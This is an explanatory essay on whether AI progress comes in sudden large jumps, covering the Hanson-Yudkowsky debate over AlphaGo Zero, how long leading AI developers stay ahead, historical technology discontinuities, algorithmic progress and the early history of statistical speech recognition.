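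Earlier versions of AlphaGo had one neural network that suggested good moves and another that evaluated positions. Both guided a tree search, which looks ahead by exploring likely sequences of moves. In AlphaGo Zero, a single network did both jobs. The search it guided usually found better moves than the network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle continued over millions of games.

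DeepMind discarded the expert games, the hand-designed descriptions of the board and the separate networks. It kept the tree search, learning by self-play and Google's specialised chips. The network used a known design, the residual network. Signals in a residual network can skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The program also had the rules of Go from the start, so it could simulate the result of any move perfectly.

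Yudkowsky thought the most important thing AlphaGo Zero discarded was human knowledge. Players had developed opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and the program did better without them. He had understood Hanson to say that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He also took Hanson's view to imply that one laboratory should not be able to get far ahead, because it would need many components from other companies. But AlphaGo Zero was simple enough for one laboratory to build alone. Yudkowsky suggested that if others could not reproduce it, they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas.

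He was also struck by how fast computer Go improved. In about two years, and with no self-improving AI involved, the best programs went from not coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Yudkowsky had bet against such fast progress and lost money.

AlphaGo Zero accounts for only part of the measured gain in performance over those two years, though, because it was the last of several steps. An earlier version had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Just before that match, forecasts on two public sites gave the program about a 65% chance of winning. As an idea, AlphaGo Zero was largely a simplification of earlier work, and it had little immediate practical value because little money depends on playing Go well.

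DeepMind's researchers had also spent those two years learning which parts of the program mattered. The finished method needed little knowledge of Go, but finding it may have taken many small discoveries about training neural networks. The case is strong evidence that a general method can replace specialized knowledge of a subject, but weaker evidence that such a method comes from one large insight.

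Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities. A sorting program orders a list faster than any person, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, beats people at many predictions. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind. But he noted that programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and mainly struggle to manage the complexity. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last general tool needed, or close to the last.

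He suggested judging the question by how complex the most capable broad systems turn out to be. This test is difficult to apply to neural networks because a short training procedure can produce billions of weights. The same system looks simple if we count what people designed, but extremely complex if we count what it learned. The complexity of the design matters more for forecasting, since it determines how many discoveries human researchers have to make.

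Yudkowsky expected Hanson's side to argue that Go differs from the real world, where no program can generate unlimited perfect practice. He wanted them to state this assumption explicitly, so that later evidence could count against it. Language models have since provided a partial test. Their general training procedure worked, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it relied on text in which people had recorded what they knew, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

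### How much one large advance should change the estimate

How well Hanson's earthquake comparison answers AlphaGo Zero depends on how certain the estimate of lumpiness was beforehand. So does how much evidence two large advances in a row would add.

Compare two versions of the Pareto model, in which a lower exponent concentrates more value in the largest advances. Suppose the exponent is 1.1 if AI is very lumpy and 1.5 if it is only moderately so. The chance that a randomly chosen advance is worth more than 100 times the smallest is 0.01^1.1, or 0.63%, in the first case and 0.01^1.5, or 0.1%, in the second. Such an advance is thus 6.3 times as likely if AI is very lumpy. By Bayes' rule,

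odds that AI is very lumpy, afterwards = odds beforehand × 6.3

A second advance of this size multiplies the odds by 6.3 again, or by about 40 in total.

| Probability beforehand that AI is very lumpy | After one such advance | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 29% |
| 10% | 41% | 82% |
| 50% | 86% | 98% |

Someone who starts at 1% can remain doubtful after a single large advance, as Hanson does, but someone who starts undecided should be mostly convinced by it. His answer is therefore consistent, but it gives people who do not share his initial confidence no reason to adopt it. Only the history of innovation can justify that confidence, and the evidence there is mixed.

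The calculation probably overstates the evidence, since Yudkowsky chose AlphaGo Zero because it was impressive, rather than at random. Among a thousand advances, the chance of at least one this large is 99.8% if AI is very lumpy and 63% if it is only moderately so. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that AI is very lumpy by only 1.6, which moves someone who started undecided to about 61%. This objection defends Hanson's position better than the earthquake comparison alone.

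It is also unclear what would count as two in a row. Successive versions of AlphaGo shared a team and most of their methods, so they are not independent evidence. One reader of Hanson's reply thought AlphaGo Zero was perhaps the third or fourth success for neural networks, after image recognition and Atari video games. If each was a separate large advance, Hanson's condition was arguably met some time ago. If they were all applications of one advance, that advance was very broad but still counts only once. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, but he and his critics would first need to agree on how to count them.

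### Christiano and Byrnes on sudden advances

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expects few large jumps, but for a different reason from Hanson's. He argues that if a problem is valuable and many capable people work on it, someone will usually build a mediocre solution before anyone builds an excellent one.

For example, suppose a new method could eventually make a system ten times as useful. Its first working version might add only 20%, but in a large market even that is worth a lot of money, so other teams invest in the method and improve it. By the time it delivers the tenfold gain, it has passed through many intermediate stages, and several companies probably have it. Christiano can therefore accept that intelligence has a simple core and that progress may become extremely fast, while still expecting progress to be continuous.

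The argument holds only if early versions are useful and investors notice them. It fails for an invention like the atomic bomb, whose partial versions produce no explosion. It also applies poorly to Go, where few people stood to make money from a slightly better program. So AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence against Christiano, however large its advance was.

Yudkowsky raised another possible counterexample, EfficientZero, when he and Christiano debated in 2021. The program learned video games from much less practice than earlier programs needed. Yudkowsky asked whether a three-, five- or tenfold gain in efficiency would count against Christiano's view. One participant was puzzled that DeepMind had not already tried one of EfficientZero's main ideas, which researchers had been discussing since about 2018. Perhaps a crowded field had missed something valuable, which would support Yudkowsky, or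 perhaps few people cared about this kind of efficiency, in which case Christiano's rule did not apply. To decide, one would need to know how much effort had gone into the problem before EfficientZero.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms to learn what they imply about AI safety, thinks a sudden advance could still come from a new paradigm. He doubts that language models will lead to the most powerful AI, and expects it to come from an approach closer to how the human brain learns. If this approach has a simple core, researchers might go quickly from unimpressive results to very powerful systems.

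The human brain is the main reason to think such a core exists. Evolution did not give people separate abilities for chemistry, computer programming and theoretical physics, since our ancestors did none of these things. The same brain learned all of them. This shows that a mind does not need a special tool for each subject, but it could still need many tools. Hanson could argue that the brain combines many narrow tools to learn a new subject, as a carpenter does to build a wardrobe.

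Byrnes's view also suggests how a large jump could be an exception to Christiano's rule. While a new paradigm performs worse than language models, most money and talent will stay with language models, even if the AI industry as a whole is crowded. Once the new method works, its developers could run it on computers the industry has already built, so its performance might rise quickly. But companies working on language models would have strong reason to adopt the method as soon as it clearly showed promise. How suddenly it arrived would then depend on how much it could improve before they noticed.

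### How long leaders stay ahead

If large insights give their owners a lasting advantage, the best AI developer should stay ahead for a long time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead from then through June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4 was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

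These figures understate how long companies led, because they count a new lead even when a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In 2025, GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error.

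The lead has changed again since that count, which treats GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, as the current leader. Epoch's data now give a higher score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose from about 126 to 159, an average of roughly two points per change of leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps since GPT-4 as faster but smaller. But frequent releases make each step smaller even if the underlying discoveries are large.

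Another way to measure a lead is by how long followers take to catch up. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models. The average gap was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The four-month figure favors open models because it counts one as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. The delay is six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap of eight points is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems. It separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven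 months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Lags of several months between AI developers fit Hanson's view better than the idea that one insight puts a project far ahead of everyone else. But rivals may also be catching up by copying large insights, since employees change companies, researchers publish papers, and a developer can distil a stronger model.

Similar spending would also keep leads short. The leading developers can buy or rent comparable chips, often from the same suppliers, and most train on much of the same public text. If performance depends heavily on these inputs, companies that spend similar amounts will get similar results even if one has slightly better ideas. Yudkowsky has said that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems need, and by how fast they improve with more computation. The low complexity supports his belief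 in simple, general methods, but the gains from computation weaken his prediction about leads, because a rival can buy computation much more easily than it can work out a secret method.

GPT-4's long lead may have come from spending. Epoch's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5. Rivals needed time to raise money, obtain chips and complete a training run of similar size. This could explain much of the year they took to overtake GPT-4, even if OpenAI had no large secret insight.

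The index also cannot be used to test the most extreme part of Yudkowsky's case, which concerns an AI whose improvements to itself keep leading to further improvements. He would expect ordinary competition until one project passed that threshold, so seven-week leads before then are little evidence of what would follow. They make it likely that several rivals would be only months from the threshold when the first project reached it. Whether that is close enough to compete depends on how fast the leader then improves. A six-month delay is half a doubling if capability doubles every year, but 26 doublings if it doubles every week.

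## How often technologies and algorithms have advanced by jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky argue mostly from cases they picked themselves, such as Engelbart's tools and AlphaGo Zero. To find out how common large jumps are, someone has to collect many histories of progress and measure the steps in all of them the same way. Researchers have tried this for technologies from pyramids to superconductors, for computer algorithms, and for contests that attract thousands of solutions.

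### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Suppose a record of 600 units has stood for five years, after rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the machine arrived 95 years early. For a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year,

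size of the jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly gain − years since the old record

For a trend that grows by a fixed percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

size of the jump in years = log(new record ÷ old record) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate) − years since the old record

A jump of at least ten years counts as substantial, and one of at least a hundred years as large. The researchers call a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it.

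Because the method subtracts the years that have passed, it leaves out some sudden progress. AI Impacts notes that if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, there is no discontinuity by this measure.

The method also requires much larger improvements in fast-moving fields. A tenfold improvement five years after the last record is a jump of 111 years if the trend was 2% growth a year, but less than eight years if it was 20%. At 20% growth, a large discontinuity would require an improvement of more than 80 million times. AI could therefore have clear breakthroughs without any large discontinuities. In chess, the best programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Even a ten-year jump would require a gain of 500 points, enough for the new program to score about 95% against the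 old one.

### Ten clear jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | Size of ship | About 400 |
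| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
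| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But early aeroplanes flew just a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown made one in 1919, sixteen years of improvements had made aeroplanes much faster, and their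 flight raised the transatlantic speed record to about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

The missile crossed a similar threshold. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that people who compared the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, even though the transatlantic record alone showed no sign of it.

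The ceramic superconductor looks more like a breakthrough in ideas. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 mercury became the first known superconductor, working below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record temperature rose slowly after that. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of ceramics that worked at about that limit, and a year later YBa2Cu3O7 passed 90 kelvin. The 1986 discovery was more important as an idea, but the 1987 compound produced the larger jump. The record also rose faster afterwards, by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41.

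Penicillin, by contrast, did not produce a jump in any measure that AI Impacts examined. Syphilis was one of its main early uses, and AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug, called the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, but taking it was a terrible experience. Penicillin's main advantage may have been that patients could tolerate it. AI Impacts found no figures for how tolerable treatments were, but they were already improving so quickly that a jump is not obvious in that measure either.

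Some of the ten jumps depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size normally grows exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

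This mismatch between size and usefulness may be common. Of the 39 large discontinuities, 32 were in features that are desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. None were in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits Christiano's view that valuable problems see few large jumps. It also means that counting jumps in performance probably overstates how often practical value jumps.

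### From ten cases to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering a reward for them, and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data.

Relying on people's suggestions can greatly overstate how common large jumps are. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 40 of those 50 but only 85 of the other 950. Then 32% of the suggested trends contain a jump, although the true rate is 5%. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound, and Grace lists a more random sample among the questions still to investigate. The ten events are also not independent, since four come from three closely related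 measures of speed across the Atlantic.

A forecaster who still wants a base rate can count jumps per year or per new record. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year in each trend, or about 2% over twenty years. They made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies about a 50% chance over fifty new records. The two rates agree if a new record comes every 14 years, but they differ greatly for an AI benchmark with new records every few weeks. Neither applies well to such a benchmark, because a century of progress at its recent pace would be an almost unimaginable improvement.

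The share of progress that came from jumps is more useful for the dispute about lumpiness than how often jumps occurred. On average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a log scale. Among trends with at least one such discontinuity, the average was 38%. Even in a sample chosen for its jumps, most measured progress came in other ways, as Hanson would expect.

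However, this 16% excludes the 25 large discontinuities that were not robust. Some of those may have been real jumps that the researchers could not distinguish from noise in poor data. Because this omission lowers the estimate while the choice of cases raises it, the true share for technology in general could be above or below 16%.

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI. Neither chess programs nor AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, produced a jump of more than ten years' progress.

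### Six areas of algorithms

Software might advance more suddenly than ships or bridges, because nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, gives this as one reason some people expect a massive jump in AI. She had already tested the idea on older software in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning.

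She estimated that, on a log scale, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined speedup. For example, if faster hardware sped up a task 1,000 times, better algorithms sped it up another 32 to 1,000 times. Algorithms have a similar share in recent estimates for AI training, although the rest there includes spending on more chips as well as using faster ones.

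Most of the improvement was incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap given to a weaker player) a year for three decades. Progress was less even over shorter periods. In one series of matches against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another three years it did not fall.

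Chess also had a jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. One rating list moved to faster computers at the same time, which added to the apparent gain, but the jump also appears on lists that kept the same hardware. Grace later described the jump as only four years ahead of the trend, but it stands out because the rest of the curve is so smooth.

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems have improved in much larger jumps. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The solver must find values that make the whole formula true, or show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check computer chip designs, for example. João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the leading solvers of 1996, compiled the times that the best solvers of each period took on particular problems. The solving times for four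 of these problems have very different histories.

| Problem | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 seconds | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B | 1,805 seconds | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| C | over 3,000 seconds | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
| D | over 3,000 seconds | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

On problem B, solvers became about 16,000 times faster in two years and then only 11 times faster over the next five. The first step accounts for 80% of the total improvement on a log scale, which makes it a breakthrough in measured performance. On problem A, two large improvements each accounted for about half of the total. Solvers made no visible progress on problem C until 2001.

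Marques-Silva chose his problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the solvers ran on. Grace also examined 189 problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best time for solving them fell by an average of 35% over two years, but the reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%. An engineer who needs one particular problem solved may therefore wait years and then see it solved in seconds, while the average for all users improves steadily.

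Faster computers sped up certain simulations of magnetic materials by about three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms added another seven. These figures come from a report that argued for funding large simulations, so they are probably not typical, and they don't show whether the seven orders came from one insight or many.

The same uncertainty applies to all six areas, because Grace had data on results but very little on the work behind them. She also chose areas where progress is easy to measure, and warned that such measures tend to overestimate the progress people care about. The study is from 2013, so it largely predates deep learning.

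### Long waits and bursts of records

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how often people set new records. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets, which cover superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing, programming contests and a laboratory experiment in which people took turns to improve a wheel. For AI, they used 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. The AI histories are fairly short, with an average of about 27 algorithms per task.

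A solution counts as a record if it beats every earlier solution to the same task. The study measures time in attempts instead of years. In all nine datasets, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any. Waiting times were heavy-tailed, so a few very long waits took up much of the total effort. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait tended to be.

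In all the datasets, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would if every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution. With random draws, attempt number n would be the best so far with probability 1/n, so a thousand attempts would produce about 7.5 records and ten thousand only about 9.8. If each attempt instead had a fixed chance of beating the record, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records.

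Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model that combines two kinds of innovation:

1. A solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1. Its performance is a weighted sum of the scores.
2. With probability r, an innovator attempts a radical reset and draws a new random score for every component.
3. Otherwise, the innovator attempts an incremental refinement, which keeps the best solution so far but draws a new score for one component.
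4. If the refinement raises that component's score, it sets a record and the search moves to another component. If it fails, the next refinement tries the same component again.

The last step produces the bursts. After k draws for a component, the next draw has a 1/(k + 1) chance of beating them all, so success becomes less likely the longer people work on that component. Once somebody succeeds, the search moves to a component that has had less attention, where another success may come quickly.

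Suppose people have made n attempts and set the last record Q attempts ago. The chance that they must wait at least w more attempts for the next record is approximately

P(wait ≥ w) = n ÷ (n + w) × Q ÷ (Q + w)

The first fraction is the chance that no reset succeeds during the wait, and the second is the chance that no refinement does. After 1,000 attempts, if the last record is 10 attempts old, the chance of waiting at least another 100 attempts for the next record is about 8%. If the last record is 500 attempts old, the chance is 76%.

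The model also explains why tasks in the same field have such different histories. An early burst or a long wait has lasting effects, so luck averages out very slowly. After n attempts, the variation between tasks, relative to the average number of records, is proportional to 1 ÷ √(ln n), so going from a thousand attempts to a million reduces it by less than a third. It would shrink much faster if records were independent events. A forecaster could therefore know a field's average rate of progress well and still be badly wrong about one benchmark.

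### Why counting records cannot settle the dispute

After n attempts, the model predicts that the number of records will grow roughly as

(1 − r) × n ÷ ln n + r × ln n

where the first term comes from refinements and the second from resets. If half of 1,000 attempts are resets, this gives about 72 records from refinements and three or four from resets. At first sight this strongly supports Hanson, since about 95% of the records come from small steps.

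Yin and Wang count records but don't measure their value, which is what Hanson's claim is about. Suppose a field has 95 refinements that each improve performance by 1%, and five successful resets. If each reset doubles performance, the resets make up 79% of the total improvement on a log scale. If each reset adds only 10%, they make up 34%. Yudkowsky would be right in the first case and Hanson in the second, even though the number and timing of records would be the same in both.

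The model cannot supply the missing values either, because it assumes for simplicity that the results of resets vary more than all the accumulated refinements. Its main predictions are also the same for any value of r below 1, including zero. This makes the model widely applicable, but long waits and bursts of records could occur even in a field where nobody attempts anything radical, so these patterns do not show how often people do.

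The study has more evidence on how long leaders stay ahead. In one series of programming contests, the organisers sometimes hid all solutions for the first two days. Participants set records at about 2.3 times the rate when solutions were visible as when they were hidden. In data-science contests where rivals could not see the best solution, the current record holder kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance of setting one fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

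Yin and Wang conclude that access to the best solution gives its owner a growing advantage, and suggest that the same may happen with closed AI models. The record holders may simply have been the strongest competitors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access. But the contests are some evidence that a leader could stay ahead through many small steps if it can keep them secret.

### Weak first versions

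A jump in performance often comes well before the technology is useful. According to AI Impacts, the first version of a major new technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough of the drug to save the first patient.

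The 1858 telegraph cable is the most extreme example. It sent short messages at a speed more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend, one of the largest jumps in the investigation. But a message of 98 words took 16 hours to send, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks, and customers had to wait until 1866 for one that lasted.

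Such poor beginnings occur because inventors trying to reach a milestone first concentrate on the one quality it requires and sacrifice others. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, which needed enough range to cross the ocean but did not have to carry bombs. A team that insisted on a practical aircraft would have faced a harder problem and probably lost the race.

Rapid improvement often follows a jump, partly because the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements to make. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. That is about 30 doublings, twice as many as in the previous century and a half. In Grace's larger investigation, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one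 such change coincided with a discontinuity. She cautioned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

Most of the measured gain in light intensity came after the laser's invention but depended on it, so the credit is hard to divide between the invention and later improvements, as with oil refining. The pattern still suggests that forecasters should be careful about dismissing a new method because its first results are poor, since progress is often fastest in the years just after a weak first version.

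The rule has exceptions. Progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. The first nuclear weapon was already devastating because the wartime project had to produce a usable bomb quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. AI Impacts suggests that a multi-billion-dollar government project could likewise make the first version of some AI capability very powerful.

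The post's author gave roughly even odds that at least one of its general claims is mostly wrong, and acknowledged that the examples came largely from the search for discontinuities. One reader objected that AI might be more like large ships and buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of things people already know how to make. The author found this plausible but unlikely, because most AI capabilities people worry about are worth far more than a taller building. If the reader is right, there may be no clear first version to watch for, and the size of the largest system will depend mainly on how much someone is willing to spend.

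## Speech recognition before deep learning

Speech recognition has a record of the work behind its results, which Grace's data on algorithms mostly lacked. From the late 1980s, American government agencies regularly gave competing laboratories the same recordings to transcribe, and the laboratories published how much each change to their systems had helped. The field had also recently replaced its basic method, so its history offers a rare chance to compare the new method with the improvements that followed.

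The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the machine's output with a correct transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and then counts them:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "show the ships in port" and the machine writes "show ships in the fort". One word is missing, one is inserted and one is wrong, so the error rate is three out of five, or 60%. The rate can exceed 100% if the machine inserts enough words. All mistakes count equally, so omitting "the" raises the rate as much as writing "fort" for "port".

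### Matching stored templates

A recogniser first cuts the sound into short slices, called frames, usually about a hundred per second. It describes each frame by a few numbers, such as the strength of the sound at different frequencies. The simplest early systems stored a recording of each word as a sequence of frames, called a template. They compared each new recording with every template and chose the closest.

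The difficulty is that people never say a word at quite the same speed twice. Suppose, with one number per frame, that a word's template is 1, 5, 2, and that somebody says the word more slowly, giving 1, 1, 5, 5, 2. Comparing the first three frames in order gives a distance of 0 + 4 + 3 = 7, although the two recordings contain the same sounds. Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching one sequence to fit the other. Let d(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the recording and frame j of the template, and D(i, j) the smallest total distance for matching everything up to those frames. Then

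D(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1)

The computer fills in a table of these values from the start of the word to the end, so it finds the best match without trying every possible match. In the example, the total distance falls to zero.

Stretching corrects for differences in speed, but not for differences between voices or for the way a sound changes next to other sounds. Fluent speech also has no gaps between words to mark where the machine should start comparing.

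In 1971 ARPA (now DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on connected speech. A study group had recommended drawing on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Reddy and two co-authors, people expected that the higher levels might require significant breakthroughs in AI. In Hearsay, an early system from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, separate modules for different kinds of expertise cooperated on each sentence. This design was much more complex than the method that eventually prevailed.

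### Choosing the most probable sentence

The statistical approach treats recognition as a guess about which words would best explain the sound. If W is a sequence of words, the machine should choose the W with the highest probability given the sound. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as choosing the W that maximises

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. An acoustic model estimates it, using a pronunciation dictionary that breaks each word into a series of basic sounds, or phones. The second factor is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which a language model estimates.

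Suppose the speaker in the earlier example mumbled the last word, and the machine has two candidate sentences. The numbers are invented, and real ones are far smaller.

| Candidate W | P(sound given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| show the ships in port | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0000008 |
| show the ships in fort | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 |

The sound alone favours "fort", but people talk about ships in port much more often, so the first sentence scores about 27 times as high.

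The acoustic model is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM), which represents speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. A phone typically has three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. At each frame the model either stays in the same state or moves forward, so it handles slow speech by staying in states longer. The score of a path through the states is the product of the probabilities along it. If three successive states produce the observed frames with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and each of the two moves between them has a probability of 0.5, the path scores 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path, using the same kind of table as dynamic time warping.

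The language model usually predicts each word from the two before it, by counting sequences of three words, or trigrams, in a large collection of text. A trigram that never occurs there would get a probability of zero, and the machine could then never recognise it. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how his team at IBM first avoided this, by mixing three frequencies:

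P(word | two words before) = a × trigram frequency + b × word-pair frequency + c × single-word frequency

where a, b and c add up to 1.

The great practical advantage of HMMs is that a computer can learn all these probabilities from examples. As Makhoul and Schwartz explain in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, training requires recordings, their transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary, but nobody has to mark where each word or phone begins. The training algorithm finds the alignment itself, typically in about five passes through the data.

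The theory needed some practical corrections. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) notes that engineers often raise the language model's probability to a power between 8 and 20, found by experiment, and adjust the score for each extra word.

### Whether the statistical approach was a breakthrough

Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, published the mathematics of hidden Markov models in the late 1960s. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, read their papers and applied the method to speech in a system called Dragon, which he described in 1975.

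Jelinek took over IBM's speech group in 1972, when only four of its members knew anything about speech. He and a colleague had written their doctoral theses on information theory, which studies how to recover a message sent through a noisy channel. They treated the speaker's words as the message and the sound as its noisy version, which led them directly to P(sound | W) × P(W). Rabiner says in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that Baker brought HMMs to Jelinek on joining IBM in the late 1970s, but Jelinek dates his group's first papers on the statistical approach to 1975 and 1976. If the two groups arrived at the idea separately, anyone who knew the mathematics could probably have found it.

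Hidden Markov models (HMMs) were a large conceptual change because they put sounds, words and grammar into one calculation and replaced hand-written rules with probabilities learned from data. But most of their parts were older, and their break with template matching was incomplete. Early HMM systems still matched each frame of audio to the nearest of a few hundred stored sound patterns, and their search for the best path closely resembled the time warping used with templates.

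A jump in measured performance is harder to find. Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best system in ARPA's first speech project. Rabiner, who worked on HMMs at Bell Labs, called the models of the late 1970s "somewhat ineffective" because they could handle only a fixed set of sound patterns, not continuous measurements. The tasks also differed too much for a fair comparison. Jelinek measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the machine must choose between at each point. He put it at about 7 for IBM's first task and 2 for the ARPA project's. Makhoul and Schwartz give a rule of thumb that errors rise with the square root of perplexity, so the same recogniser would make almost twice as many errors on IBM's task.

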